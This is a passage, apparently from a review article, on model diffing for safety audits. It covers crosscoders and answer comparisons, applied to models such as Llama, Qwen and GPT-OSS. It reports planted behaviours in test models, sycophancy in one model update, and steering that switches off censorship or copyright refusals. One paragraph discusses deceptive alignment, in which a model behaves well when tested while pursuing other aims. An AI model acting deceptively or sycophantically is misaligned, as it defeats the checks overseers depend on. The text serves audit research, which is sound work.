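$$\mathcal L_\Delta = \Big\|(h_{\text{new}}-h_{\text{old}}) - (W_{\text{new}}-W_{\text{old}})\begin{bmatrix}0\\ z_\Delta\end{bmatrix}\Big\|^2,$$

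where $W_{\text{old}}$ and $W_{\text{new}}$ hold the decoder directions for the two models and $z_\Delta$ holds the strengths of the difference entries. The zero removes the shared entries, so only the others can account for the change. The difference SAE relies on the same idea, although here the rest of the crosscoder still describes what the models share.

Finally, Kassem and colleagues had the old and new models each answer 100,000 general prompts and ran all the answers through both models. The new model's answers are likely to contain traces of its new behaviour, so the difference between the models shows up more often in the training data.

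For each test model, the Delta-Crosscoder paper examined the three difference entries whose directions were longest in the new model relative to the old. It checked whether adding or removing an entry's direction changed the trained behaviour, and whether the texts that activated the entry most made sense. By this standard, Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant entry in all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared features did so in six, and BatchTopK crosscoders did so in four or five, as the paper's counts differ.

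They also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to see whether the method would find differences where none existed. The relative norms all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the entries had a systematic effect. This is a useful check that the earlier crosscoder studies lacked, although identical copies are an easy case. A harder test would be a new model with many harmless differences, where the method would have to pick out the relevant entry from hundreds of others.

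The method did less well on the preference for cats. Steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, and a method in which an AI agent repeatedly questions the model and refines its guesses scored higher. The two methods scored about the same on the other kinds of change. Kassem and colleagues normally included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training, which an outside auditor would rarely have, but they report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

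Steering the base model with the new entries often produced the new behaviour. For example, the base model correctly rejected the claim about the oven temperature, but endorsed it once the researchers added the direction. This supports the view that narrow fine-tuning mostly makes a model use what it already had. It also means that someone analysing the base model could in principle have found the direction, but would have had no particular reason to flag it.

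### Features along a chain of models

A model can be fine-tuned several times, and small losses of features add up. If each new version kept 95% of the features of the one before, and the losses were independent, about 81% of the original features would be left after four rounds. Comparing only neighbouring versions would show just a 5% loss each time.

In *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, Horn and Elliott (2025) studied which features persist, disappear or emerge in a small chain of this kind. They trained a one-layer transformer on a mixture of simple English and Python code, then fine-tuned one copy on short children's stories and another on the programming language Lua. They used SAEs to follow the features. They then merged the two copies by spherical interpolation, which treats each set of weights as a point and takes a new point on the arc between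 them.

Merging is an interesting test of reuse because it produces a new model without further training. Both parents inherited their coordinates from the same base model, so a feature from the base model could in principle keep roughly its original direction in the merged model. A feature that only one parent learned might be weakened, because the merged weights lie partway towards a parent that lacks it.

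Comparing features at one layer can't show whether later layers still use a surviving feature in the same way. This matters because a circuit can break even if all its features persist.

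## Auditing a successor that was trained from scratch

Unlike a fine-tuned successor, one trained from scratch doesn't inherit the old model's coordinates, and it may have a different width and tokenizer. Finding what differs from the old model and examining only that would take less work than auditing the successor from the beginning, if a tool could line up the two networks well enough. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) built a tool for this in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* and tried it on open models from different companies.

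### Reserving room for differences

A crosscoder can compare models of different widths because it has a separate encoder and decoder for each, but its training favours shared entries over exclusive ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard crosscoder on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3-8B. Even among the 500 entries most specific to Llama, the Qwen direction was on average about an eighth as long as the Llama direction.

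Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) fixes in advance which entries can be exclusive. It divides the dictionary into a set $I_A$ that only model A uses, a set $I_B$ that only model B uses, and a shared set $I_S$. Training minimises, summed over tokens,

$$\Big\|h_A-\!\!\sum_{i\in I_A\cup I_S}\! z_i d_i^A\Big\|^2+\Big\|h_B-\!\!\sum_{i\in I_B\cup I_S}\! z_i d_i^B\Big\|^2+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}.$$

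BatchTopK keeps an average of 200 entries active per pair of activations. The last term, which has a small weight ($\alpha=0.03$), trains entries that have stopped firing to explain some of the leftover error. An entry in $I_A$ has no direction in B, so B's reconstruction error never affects its training and can't turn it into a compromise between the two models.

The main version had 131,072 entries, with 5% reserved for each model and 90% shared. The researchers chose these percentages before training, so they don't measure how much the models have in common. A DFC trained on two identical models would still have about 13,100 exclusive entries, and the last term in the loss would push idle ones to represent something.

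### Lining up different tokenizers

The DFC trains on pairs of activations for the same piece of text, but the two models may split the text into different tokens. For example, one model may treat "1989" as a single token while the other uses two, "198" and "9".

The alignment algorithm reads both token sequences from left to right. If the next tokens spell the same text, it pairs their activations. If they don't, it adds tokens to whichever side has spelled less so far until both sides match, then pairs only the activations at the last token of each side. In the example, it would pair the first model's "1989" with the second model's "9". The hope is that attention has already gathered the meaning of the whole number at the "9".

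Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this on 1,000 texts for each pair of models and fully aligned over 99% of them. Most failures were chat texts with unusual characters, such as emoji or curly quotation marks. They then trained on 100 million aligned pairs from a middle layer of each model, half from web text and half from chat conversations.

The algorithm skips special tokens, including the markers that separate a user's turns from the model's. This is hard to avoid because each developer uses its own markers. But when Minder and colleagues compared a base model with its chat version, about 40% of the chat-only features were mainly active on those markers, so the DFC could miss many features of this kind.

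### Tests on artificial activations

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the method on artificial activations, where they knew the true differences. They drew 2,048 random directions in 256 dimensions to serve as concepts. Each of the two artificial models had 2.5% of the concepts to itself, or 102 across both, and they shared the rest. For model B, they passed the directions through a random linear map plus an offset, to imitate a network with unrelated coordinates. An entry counted as recovering a concept if the cosine between their directions was above 0.8.

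Over five random seeds, the DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or the version with designated shared entries that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed. Its lead was largest when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts, which is probably also true of real models. All the designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with the DFC.

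The DFC also produced more false positives in most settings. Some were shared concepts that it had misclassified as exclusive, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this is acceptable in a safety audit, because missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. Whether it is acceptable depends on how many harmless features there are and how much work each one takes to check.

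The artificial test is also easier than the real problem, because a linear map exactly relates the shared concepts of the two artificial models. The best linear maps between real chat models explain only about half of the variance in the middle layers.

### The exclusivity score

For real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken built a check that doesn't rely on the crosscoder. They fitted a stitch between the two models and used it to carry an exclusive feature's direction from its own model into the other. They then steered each model with its version of the direction, at strengths from 0 to 10, on open-ended prompts such as "Tell me something". Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical). The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so 5 means the effect didn't carry over at all.

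They sampled 500 entries from each category and kept those that were interpretable and had a clear effect when used for steering. The DFC's exclusive entries received a score of 5 more often than the standard crosscoder's, which had many more scores of 1. Shared entries scored nearly the same in both designs.

A score of 5 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Here are some of the features that received it in a random sample:

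- In Llama, descriptions of hiking trails and severe winter weather.
- In Qwen, leap-year calculations, the phrase "building materials" and terms from the web framework Django.

Llama very likely represents leap years, so the stitch probably lost these directions, as stitches often do with rare and specific features.

The paper's formula may cause a further problem, because it adds the stitch's offset to each direction before steering, and a steering vector should be carried over without that offset. If the code follows the formula, it adds the same constant vector to every carried feature. This could explain why Qwen repeated phrases about "the user" in three of the five published examples, whatever the feature was about.

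### What the comparisons found

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama with Qwen3-8B, then OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They found a feature exclusive to Qwen, which they called Chinese Communist Party (CCP) alignment. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. When they suppressed the feature, Qwen described the protests and the military crackdown, and when they amplified it, Qwen defended the government's actions. They also found narrower Qwen features for Hong Kong, Taiwan and China's lending to developing countries. In Llama, amplifying an "American exceptionalism" feature produced claims of American superiority, but suppressing it had no clear effect. Steering the other model in each pair with the corresponding direction did almost nothing.

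Suppressing a copyright-refusal feature in GPT-OSS-20B led the model to attempt song lyrics and book passages it would normally decline to write, although it mostly made them up. Amplifying the feature made the model raise copyright objections to a request for a sandwich recipe. A second feature led the model to call itself ChatGPT, but reliably only once its text had started to break down. The DeepSeek model also had a CCP alignment feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken count this as a replication, but DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B, so the replication is not independent.

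Earlier work had led the researchers to expect the political features. They had not known about the copyright difference, so it is the best evidence that the method can find something nobody was looking for.

These were a few features out of thousands. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a description of each entry and flagged those that looked relevant to safety or ideology, and the researchers then looked for clear effects:

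| Model | Exclusive entries | Active and interpretable | Flagged | Presented as having a clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6,553 | 5,129 | 251 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6,553 | 4,133 | 351 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6,533 | 5,376 | 185 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6,533 | 5,455 | 276 | 2 |

The last column totals 8 of the 1,063 flagged entries, or under 1%. The true share of useful entries may be higher, since the researchers presented only the clearest cases, but they say that most of the exclusive features don't capture a meaningful difference in behaviour.

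Many flagged entries covered the same subjects in both models of a pair. Llama and Qwen each had "exclusive" features for violence, hacking, medical misinformation and attempts to get round safety rules, and both refused such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that the two models produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. The reserved slots could also explain the overlap, if a shared feature ended up as a separate exclusive entry for each model.

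They also caution that exclusivity applies only to representations. The claim is that Qwen has a direction for CCP alignment with no linear counterpart in Llama, though Llama may still have learned the concept. The method also cannot show whether a developer trained a behaviour on purpose or it came from the data.

### Stability across runs

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five DFCs on Llama and Qwen. Three reserved 5% of the entries for each model and differed only in their random seed, and the other two reserved 1% and 3%. They also trained one standard crosscoder. The table shows which exclusive features of political interest they found each time:

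| Feature | Standard crosscoder | DFC, 1% | DFC, 3% | DFC, 5% (three seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism | No | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending | No | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong; Taiwan | No | No | No | 2 of 3 each |
| Falun Gong; origins of COVID-19; South China Sea; Native Americans; conservative opposition | No | No | No | 1 of 3 each |

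The paper gives two counts for American exceptionalism. The results section reports 2 of 3, counting only the runs with 5% reserved, and the limitations section reports 4 of 5, which includes the runs with 1% and 3% reserved. The count out of three is a better measure of the effect of chance, because those runs differed only in their seed.

Even the CCP feature, which turned up in every run, varied between runs. In one run its description was about human rights and dissent in China, and in another it covered authoritarian governments in general, including Cuba and Ethiopia. An auditor who saw only the second description might have taken the feature for ordinary knowledge about politics.

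The standard crosscoder ranked its version of the CCP feature 1,898th by relative decoder norm. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that someone who read only the 1,310 most exclusive entries, the number the smallest DFC reserved, would have missed it. This cutoff favors the DFC, because someone who read 6,553 entries, the number the 5% version reserved, would have reached the feature.

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (March 2026) described this work and stated that its researchers had not yet applied the method to frontier models. Neither of the two pairs compared was a model and its successor. Two generations from one laboratory would probably have more training data and habits in common than Llama and Qwen do, which might leave fewer differences to sort through. This similarity could also make the DFC less useful. In preliminary experiments on base models and their fine-tuned versions,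 Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", pairs of nearly identical features in which one is labeled exclusive to each model.

### The argument for auditing only what changed

Anthropic's post compares model diffing to reviewing a software update, where programmers read the 50 lines that changed instead of the million that didn't. It also describes an editor checking a new edition of an encyclopedia. If the previous edition was sound, any errors must be in the new entries, so the editor can skip the rest.

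Applied to AI models, the argument requires that the developer understood the old model well enough to trust it, that shared features do the same job in both models, and that the comparison misses no difference that matters. If all three premises held, examining the exclusive features would be as good as a fresh audit, but the available evidence gives reasons to doubt each one.

### Dangers the old model already had

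Comparing a new model with its audited predecessor can't justify more confidence in the new model than the audit justified in the old one. No one fully understands any large model, so the parts of the old model that its auditors never understood may also be in the new one, and the comparison gives no reason to examine them.

The choice of reference model therefore strongly affects what an audit finds. The CCP alignment feature stood out in Qwen because Llama lacked a counterpart. If an auditor had used Qwen3-8B as the reference for the DeepSeek model built on it, the feature would probably have been in the shared set, and nobody would have flagged it. A laboratory that compares its new model with its previous one chooses the reference most likely to have the same faults.

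The shared set can contain harmful concepts, as another experiment by Jiralerspong and Bricken shows. To check that the DFC had aligned the two models properly, they took directions in Llama for "evil", "sycophantic" and "hallucinating" behaviour, which they had found without a crosscoder. For each direction, they picked the ten closest shared entries and averaged the matching Qwen directions, giving more weight to the closer ones. In the published examples, steering Qwen with these averages produced similar behaviour, such as excessive flattery. These are only sample responses, but they suggest that the alignment works. The ten entries for "evil" included descriptions of torture, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety measures, all of which an auditor who read only the exclusive entries would have skipped.

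The team also can't assume it has already reviewed the crosscoder's shared entries. The crosscoder learns a new dictionary for both models, so its entries are not the ones the team labelled when it studied the old model. Even two SAEs for the same model often disagree, so the team would have to connect its old findings to the new entries before it could skip anything. Starting the crosscoder from the old model's dictionary might help, if the entries kept their meanings during training.

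### Old features in new uses

Both the paper and Anthropic's post suggest that a diff might have caught the sycophancy in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before its release. But the exclusive entries could miss a change like this. The persona experiment suggests that Llama and Qwen, which come from different companies, can both represent sycophancy with shared features. The older GPT-4o very likely had those features too, and the update may only have made them active more often.

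The DFC is poorly suited to detecting this kind of change because a shared entry has a single strength for both models. The standard crosscoder averages the two encoders' outputs before applying BatchTopK, and the DFC's shared entries appear to work the same way. If a feature has strength 4 in the new model on some text and 0 in the old one, the average is 2, so the crosscoder reconstructs the feature at half strength in the new model and wrongly adds it to the old one. The change then appears only as reconstruction error. A team could look for such cases by running each model's encoder separately and listing the shared entries whose strengths differ most, which would take little compute once the crosscoder exists.

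The training text makes the problem worse because both models read the same web pages and chat logs, written by people and other models. A feature for manipulation may fire equally often in both models when they read about a con artist, but more often in the new one when they write their own replies. Kassem and colleagues' Delta-Crosscoder addressed this by including answers the two models had written, and a comparison between separately trained models could do the same.

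Later layers may also use an unchanged feature differently, as happened with the GPT-2 feature that Chen and colleagues carried into a larger model. Comparing versions of software has the same limitation, because an unchanged function can fail when new code calls it with inputs it wasn't designed to handle. Programmers therefore rerun their tests after an update rather than only reading the changed lines.

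### Differences that the comparison misses

Jiralerspong and Bricken found ten political features across three DFCs that differed only in their seed. One run found nine of them, another found three and the third found four, which gives a rough idea of how much one run can miss.

Ecologists use counts like these to estimate how many species a survey missed. If $m$ surveys find $f_1$ species only once and $f_2$ exactly twice, a standard estimate of the number never seen is

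$$\frac{m-1}{m}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}=\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{5^2}{2\times4}\approx 2.$$

By this estimate, there are about twelve such features, and a single run revealed between a quarter and three quarters of them. These counts are very small, and the researchers may have searched the richest run most closely, so this is only a guess at the scale. It also leaves out anything the method can't detect in any run.

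More seeds wouldn't fix the crosscoder's other limitations. It explained 82% of the variance in the activations, and a difference between the models could lie in the other 18%. It covered only one layer of each model. Its loss excluded unusually large activations, which affected Qwen most, especially at the start of a text. It was also trained on general text, so it had little chance to learn features that are active mainly in other settings, such as long tasks with software tools.

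The later filtering can also lose features. Claude Opus 4.1 flagged entries based on short descriptions, and the researchers then favoured those with a clear effect when used for steering. Features for Falun Gong in Qwen and for Native American history in Llama had relevant descriptions but no consistent effect. They may be harmless, or each may be one of several features that act together.

Running the DFC on two copies of a model trained from different seeds would be a useful control. The copies behave almost identically, so nearly every "exclusive" feature would be a false positive, and counting them would help estimate how much of a real successor's list to discount. Planting a known behaviour in one copy would then measure how often the method detects a real difference.

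Until someone has run tests like these, a DFC is best used as Jiralerspong and Bricken propose, as a first screen to decide what to examine with other checks. It is fairly inexpensive to run at the scale they tried. Recording the activations took about a day on three graphics processors, and training each crosscoder took about a day on one. Describing the features and testing the descriptions took around 500,000 requests to Claude Opus 4.1 per experiment. Auditors would need to repeat all of this for each new model.

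### Comparing answers instead of activations

A team could also avoid the alignment problem by comparing the models' answers instead of their internals. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then listed the differences between each pair of answers. Software grouped similar differences, and Gemini turned each group into a hypothesis such as "Model A gives shorter answers".

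To test the hypotheses, they collected answers to 500 new prompts. Gemini judged which of the two answers fitted a hypothesis better, or whether it applied to neither, without knowing which model the hypothesis was about. If a hypothesis applies to $n_+$ of the $n$ prompts in the predicted direction and to $n_-$ in the opposite direction, then

$$\text{frequency}=\frac{n_++n_-}{n},\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{n_+}{n_++n_-}.$$

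Earlier work had used a single score, $(n_+-n_-)/n$, which does not separate how often a hypothesis applies from how often it is right. A hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores 0.1, as does one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time. The first could describe a rare but serious behaviour, whereas the second is barely better than a coin toss.

Kempf and colleagues also had three language models rate how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis was. They measured how many hypotheses the judge accepted on the original prompts, to check that the data supported the hypotheses.

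They compared this method with one that uses an SAE from a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, which reads both models' answers. The SAE method picks the features that fire more often on one model's answers and turns them into hypotheses. Unlike a crosscoder, it doesn't use the internals of the two models under comparison.

The two methods did about equally well on accuracy, frequency and interestingness. The language model's hypotheses were more abstract, and the judge usually accepted more of them. In a version of Qwen-2.5-7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice. The language model's hypothesis about this had 100% accuracy and 3.4% frequency. Only the language model method found that the fine-tuned Qwen's answers had become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

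They also compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a later preview, which is closer to a developer's real problem than either DFC pair. Both methods found that the preview used more tables, and a direct count confirmed this, with tables in 13.9% of answers, up from 0.7%. The SAE method described the change as more pipe and hyphen characters, which draw tables in plain text. This is correct but less useful than "more tables" to someone deciding whether to release the model.

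Neither method found the planted behaviour in a version of Gemma-2-9B fine-tuned to assume that the user was a woman. Both reported side effects, such as shorter and less detailed answers. Kempf and colleagues later found that the model never stated this assumption in its answers to their prompts, so comparing those answers could not have revealed it. They think access to the model's internals might have done so.

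Rare behaviour causes a similar difficulty. If a model does something harmful on one prompt in 10,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 prompts is $1-0.9999^{1000}$, or about 10%. Only a team that already suspects the behaviour could choose prompts that make it more likely. Using Gemini both to propose and to judge the hypotheses may also add blind spots, since any difference it misses when proposing them is never judged.

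The most serious concern is a model that behaves well whenever it might be under test while pursuing other aims, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Barez and colleagues argue that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to this, and comparing models' answers has the same weakness. A comparison of internals could in principle find the representations behind such a strategy, but the features Jiralerspong and Bricken validated don't show that it can. Qwen's censorship and GPT-OSS's copyright refusals both appear in the models' answers, so a language model comparing those answers would probably have found them with suitable prompts. With the DFC, nobody had to choose prompts about Tiananmen Square, although its users still had to pick the feature out of thousands.

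For a successor trained from scratch, comparing answers is the easier place to start, because it needs no access to weights and no alignment between tokenizers. Kempf and colleagues say that neither of their methods has been tested enough to serve as a safety audit by itself. Their results also don't show whether a crosscoder would add anything, since their SAE method read only the models' answers. The planted assumption about the user's gender would be a good test for a crosscoder, because both of their methods missed it.

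## Capabilities that the older model did not have

Comparing two models' answers can show that the newer one solves problems the older one couldn't, but not how it solves them. An analysis of the older model may help least with those problems. If the newer model relies on a mechanism that the older one lacked, researchers have no labelled features, probes or traced circuits for that mechanism to reuse.

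New abilities can also bring new risks. A model that can't break into a computer network poses no danger of that kind, whatever its tendencies, but a successor that can needs safeguards that its developer never had to design before. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand may widen as models grow, because new kinds of reasoning emerge that no one can yet trace. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* argues for model diffing partly on the grounds that whatever changed during fine-tuning "seems likely to capture most safety-relevant circuitry".

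If so, a high carry-over rate could be misleading. Suppose 95% of the old features hold for a new model, but half of the ways it could do serious harm depend on the other 5%. A team relying on its old labels would miss half of those dangers. The features in that 5% may also be the hardest to study. Chen and colleagues' stitches often lost specific, meaning-related features, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found model-exclusive features harder to interpret than shared ones.

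The rival view is that new abilities mostly come from strengthening or recombining mechanisms a model already has. Training adjusts weights in small steps, so improving an existing part may be easier than building a new one. If recombination is responsible, researchers should be able to produce the new ability in the old model by activating its existing parts at the right moments. An ability that comes from new mechanisms should instead depend on features that the old model lacks.

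### When features appear during training

EleutherAI saved 154 versions of each Pythia model during training, which lets researchers see when features form. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 of these versions at once, for the models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They measured how strongly each version represented a feature by the length of the feature's decoder vector for that version.

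In roughly the first thousand of 143,000 training steps, the models mostly learned how common each token is and which tokens follow which. Most of the features that training created began to form around step 1,000, and most of them lasted for more than 60% of the saved versions. At about the same step, their directions turned sharply, becoming nearly perpendicular to their earlier ones, and then rotated only gradually.

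More complex features tended to form later. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features and features sensitive to wider context mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues also had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5. These ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the step at which each feature was strongest, so timing accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in complexity.

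This gives some support to the worry about new features. A model that trains for longer would probably keep most of its early features and add others that are somewhat more complex. But all the versions come from a single training run, so they share coordinates in a way that a successor trained from scratch would not.

### New features behind an old ability

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, looked at how models learn to match verbs to their subjects. They trained crosscoders on saved versions of three models with about a billion parameters each. For each feature, they estimated the indirect effect (IE), which is how far disabling the feature would push the model towards the wrong verb. They then computed each version's share of the total:

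$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'}|\text{IE}_{c'}|}.$$

If a feature's effects in three successive versions of a model are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.15, the versions' shares of the total effect are 10%, 15% and 75%, so the feature matters mainly to the last version.

Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, after 128 million tokens of training to over 90% after 4 billion. It then stayed roughly level until training ended at 286 billion tokens, but the features responsible continued to change. Early on, the important ones included detectors for word fragments such as "-ans". By the end, features for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs had become important. The preposition feature had 99% of its effect in the final version.

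Early versions of BLOOM, a multilingual model, had separate features for some grammatical roles in English, and later versions had more features that worked across several languages. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, perhaps because their verbs follow more complex agreement rules.

So a model can acquire new features for a task it could already do. A team that re-examined only the tasks on which a successor scored higher would have missed all the changes in Pythia after 4 billion training tokens. Ge and colleagues found something similar with sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", where three features that mark the phrase between subject and verb were each the largest contributor at different times.

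Part of the mechanism may have stayed the same, since Tigges and colleagues found that a circuit's algorithm can survive training even when its attention heads swap roles. Bayazit and colleagues looked only at features in one middle layer and didn't trace how they connect. They also estimated the features' effects from gradients, which doesn't guarantee that a feature causes the behaviour.

### New entries in a larger dictionary

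A team that finds new features in a successor also has to rule out that its tool has changed. Larger models usually call for larger SAEs, and a larger SAE finds more features even when the model stays the same. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, trained SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 entries on one layer of GPT-2 small. (By stitching, they mean merging dictionaries, not mapping between models.)

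For each entry in a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE), they found the most similar decoder direction in a smaller one, and called the entry novel if the cosine similarity was 0.7 or less. They report that about 35% of entries were novel, and the other 65% were copies or finer versions of entries in the smaller SAE. For example, one entry for weekdays in the smallest SAE became separate entries for Monday, Tuesday and so on in a much larger one.

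The 0.7 cutoff was somewhat arbitrary, so they checked it by adding entries from the 1,536-entry SAE to the 768-entry one, one at a time:

| Type of entry | Lowered the reconstruction error | Raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (657) | 628 | 29 |
| Copy or finer version (879) | 281 | 598 |

Almost all the novel features, such as one for "make sure", added information that the smaller SAE lacked. They made up 43% of the larger SAE's features in this pair, compared with 35% overall. Some may reflect random differences between SAE training runs, which Bussmann and Leask did not measure separately.

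Suppose a team has a 10,000-entry dictionary for the old model and trains a 20,000-entry one for the successor. Even if both models had the same features in perfectly aligned directions, the 35% figure would suggest that about 7,000 entries would have no match. The team might report thousands of new features when it had only used a larger dictionary. Training an equally large SAE on the old model would provide a baseline.

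A larger dictionary doesn't completely solve the problem. One reader of the post pointed out that an SAE of any size can split some features too finely while missing rarer ones. A rare concept may therefore have been in the old model and look new only because the earlier dictionary was too small to include it.

### Fine-tuning that strengthens a circuit

Some of the best evidence for recombination comes from an older case study, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), which compared Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it. Each prompt described the contents of seven boxes and then asked what one of them contained. Picking one of the seven boxes' contents at random would be right 14% of the time.

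Researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. Some heads find the position of the right box in the list, others pass that position along, and a last group uses it to fetch the object in that box. To test whether the other models used the same circuit, the researchers kept those 72 heads, replaced the output of every other head with its average, and left the MLPs unchanged.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy with only Llama-7B's circuit |
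|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

Prakash and colleagues found that the old circuit accounts for at least 88% of each fine-tuned model's performance. Random circuits of the same size scored about zero. They conclude that fine-tuning enhanced the existing mechanism.

However, the old circuit accounts for less than half of the improvement. Goat was 16 points more accurate than Llama-7B, while the old circuit alone was only 7 points more accurate, or about 44% of the gain. For FLoat, the share was 38%. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits directly in the arithmetic models, they found about 175 heads in each, including roughly all of the original 72. The additional heads did the same kinds of jobs as the original ones.

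In another experiment, researchers copied the outputs of the object-fetching heads from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B. This raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned model's accuracy, so the rest of Llama-7B could already use the improved outputs.

This is about the best result a team could hope for when reusing earlier work. The old diagram had the right algorithm and many of the right heads, so the team only had to find the additions. But Llama-7B could already do the task fairly well, so the result is little evidence about abilities the older model lacked. Rai and colleagues have since found that a circuit for one version of a similar box task often fails on another, so the old circuit might not have matched so well with different wording.

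### Further tuning that adds no exclusive features

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) examines a smaller update. It compares Google's chat model Gemma-2-9b-it with a version that other researchers had tuned further using SimPO, which trains a model on preferences between answers. On LMArena, where people rate chatbots' answers, the new version scored 20 points higher overall, or 15 after adjusting for style. In mathematics, it scored 10 points higher before the adjustment and 12 points lower after it.

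A BatchTopK crosscoder with 114,688 entries, trained on the two models' activations, had no entries exclusive to either model. This fits the recombination view, but the crosscoder could have missed the change, as BatchTopK crosscoders did in about half of Kassem and colleagues' ten test models.

Boughorbel and colleagues then compared each chat model with their shared base model. They found 113 features specific to the original chat model (about 0.1% of the dictionary) and 92 specific to the SimPO version (about 0.08%). They sorted these features into categories and reported large differences, such as increases of 43.8% in linguistic capabilities and 32.8% in safety.

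These percentages are changes in each category's share of the specific features, not improvements in performance, and the counts are small. Linguistic features went from 6.25% to 8.99%, which matches 7 out of 112 and 8 out of 89. The safety shares match 18 out of 112 and 19 out of 89. In each case, the reported increase seems to come from one more feature and a smaller total. Random variation between two crosscoders could easily explain that, so these results can't show which abilities SimPO changed.

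### Reasoning models and their bases

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, are a harder test for the recombination view. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied nine of these models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the base models they were trained from. Four had learned by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards successful attempts, and four by distillation, in which a model imitates working written by a stronger one. The ninth, QwQ-32B, had learned by imitation and then by RL.

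Venhoff and colleagues tried to recreate each reasoning model's ability in its base model, in three steps:

1. They trained a very small SAE on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence of its working. The dictionaries they chose had 5 to 15 entries, which corresponded to steps such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
2. For each kind of step, they trained a steering vector that pushes the base model to write what the reasoning model would write next. A small network set the strength of the push.
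3. They then had the base model solve problems while the reasoning model read along. Wherever the two disagreed about the next token, the SAE picked the kind of step and they added the matching vector to the base model.

They measured how much of the gap in accuracy between the base model and the reasoning model this hybrid closed. Three reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B give the clearest comparison, since they have the same base. These are the results on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

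| Reasoning model | Training | Base accuracy | Hybrid accuracy | Reasoning model's accuracy | Gap closed | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B | RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 12% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% | 23% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then RL | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% | 23% |

Across three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids closed an average of 76% of the gap for the RL models. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distillation, but their results give that figure only if QwQ is included in the average. The four distilled models alone average 8.5%. The researchers conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, whereas distillation teaches it new ones.

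The controls show that the hybrid's success depended on both the choice of steps and the specific vectors. In two of the RL pairs, the full method closed about 77% of the gap, but choosing the kind of step at random closed only 20–28%. Replacing the vectors with random ones made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

The 76% average includes some very easy gains. On the two harder problem sets, the smallest RL model was only about 10 points better than its base, and the hybrid closed nearly all of that gap. For the 7B and 32B models, the hybrid closed only about half of the gap on those sets. If this pattern continued in larger models, more of their reasoning ability would be left unexplained, but four models are too few to establish a trend.

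The experiment also gives the base model a lot of help. The reasoning model identifies where the base model is about to go wrong, and steering 1.5B at random positions closed none of the gap. The vectors also come from training on the reasoning model's output. The experiment therefore suggests that the base model could carry out the steps with a small push, but not that someone studying it would have found them all. A remaining gap doesn't prove that there is a new mechanism either, since Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have found the right vectors for the distilled models.

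Other researchers have also found that a small change can be enough to recover most reasoning performance. According to Venhoff and colleagues, Ward and colleagues recovered 73–90% of it with a rank-1 adapter, which changes a weight matrix using only one pair of vectors.

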